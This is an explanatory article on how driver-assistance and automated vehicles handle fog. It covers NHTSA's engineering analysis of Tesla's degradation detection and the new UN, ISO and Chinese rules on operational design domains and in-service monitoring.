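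Fog makes a stop in the lane especially dangerous. A driver approaching at 100 km/h who reacts in one second and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 105 metres to stop. If the stopped vehicle becomes visible only at 50 metres, the driver hits it at about 84 km/h. Hazard lights may give some earlier warning, but the vehicle should leave the lane if it can still see well enough to do so, which is another reason to act while the fog is thin.

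### What the Tesla investigation has found

NHTSA opened the investigation as a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024, after four crash reports, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes an engineering analysis as the last investigative step before the agency decides. Between the two stages, the estimated number of vehicles rose from 2.4 million to 3.2 million, the figure in NHTSA's opening document (2026).

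The alleged defect is that the system fails to detect its own degraded state and warn the driver appropriately, not that cameras perform poorly in fog. A manufacturer can't answer this allegation with a higher mAP, because a detector that performs well on average may still give no sign when it is performing poorly.

Tesla introduced its degradation detection when it began to remove radar from its cars in mid-2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes under investigation if the cars had been running it at the time.

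Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. When it never detected the vehicle, there may have been no confidence score to discount, though a warning about the whole scene might have helped.

The investigation can't yet show how common such failures are. Tesla described limitations in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA has since asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which will make it possible to calculate crashes per mile. But it didn't ask for mileage by weather, which is needed to calculate the crash rate in fog.

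In its July letter, NHTSA asked about the mechanism in much more detail. It requested the threshold "on the confidence value that triggers the alert", which suggests that it expects such a value to exist, although this may not be the detector's score for a box. For two generations of a component called Vision Failsafe, it asked how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust the training and test data contain. It also asked for counts of true and false positives and negatives, which would show how often the component recognises poor visibility and how often it raises a false alarm. Those two rates determine whether the component is useful on the road.

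NHTSA also asked Tesla for the background to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of relying on cameras alone. Tesla has said that a "direct photon-counting" method eliminates camera degradation in glare. When it upgraded the investigation, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the method or in which cars. Even if the method works as described, it would not solve the problem of fog, which scatters the light from a distant car before it reaches the camera.

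Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of the 24 requests to 23 September. These include the requests about alert thresholds and changes made to reduce false braking. By early December 2026, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation.

### What the rules require

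ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise from a system's limitations when nothing has broken. For example, fog can obscure a camera's view even though a hardware check would find no fault. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

A United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for self-driving vehicles in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They cover automated driving systems, whereas Tesla's supervised system is driver assistance. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that countries approved identical rules under two agreements, and that a UN official expected them to take effect in January 2027. The version under the older agreement, Regulation No. 185, counts as adopted unless countries block it within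 six months, according to a United Nations notice (2026).

The rules are based on the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to drive. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, says that makers must describe this domain, including weather and lighting. A limit such as "visibility above 100 metres" is much more useful than "no heavy fog", because the vehicle can measure it and the maker can reproduce it in tests.

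The rules rely more on the maker's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), part of a website that tracks vehicle regulation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its purpose. A maker that wanted to use discounted confidence as a trigger for leaving the domain would thus have to justify the discount itself. This leaves room for good engineering, but two makers could set very different limits for the same fog, and an authority would have to judge both arguments.

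Officials are still working out the details. One proposed change in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* concerns a system that operates outside its operational design domain (ODD). It replaces "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions". The new wording suits weather better, since fog can form around a vehicle that entered the road in permissible conditions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a first workshop on applying the rules took place on 15 October 2026.

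China's mandatory standard GB 44721:2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, covers systems that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. If the person doesn't respond, the vehicle must carry out a "minimum risk maneuver", and it must be able to change lanes to do so. This addresses the danger of stopping in traffic, although a lane change in fog depends on the same impaired perception that prompted the handover request. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the European Union's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles.

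The duty to monitor vehicles in service may matter most for confidence signals. According to Sidley's summary, makers must investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them to the authorities and use what they learn. After a crash or near miss in fog, a maker can compare the recorded scores with the objects that were there, including those the detector never reported. For that comparison to be useful, the maker has to record visibility along with the scores and label incidents consistently. Otherwise, its data will have the same gap that NHTSA found in Tesla's.
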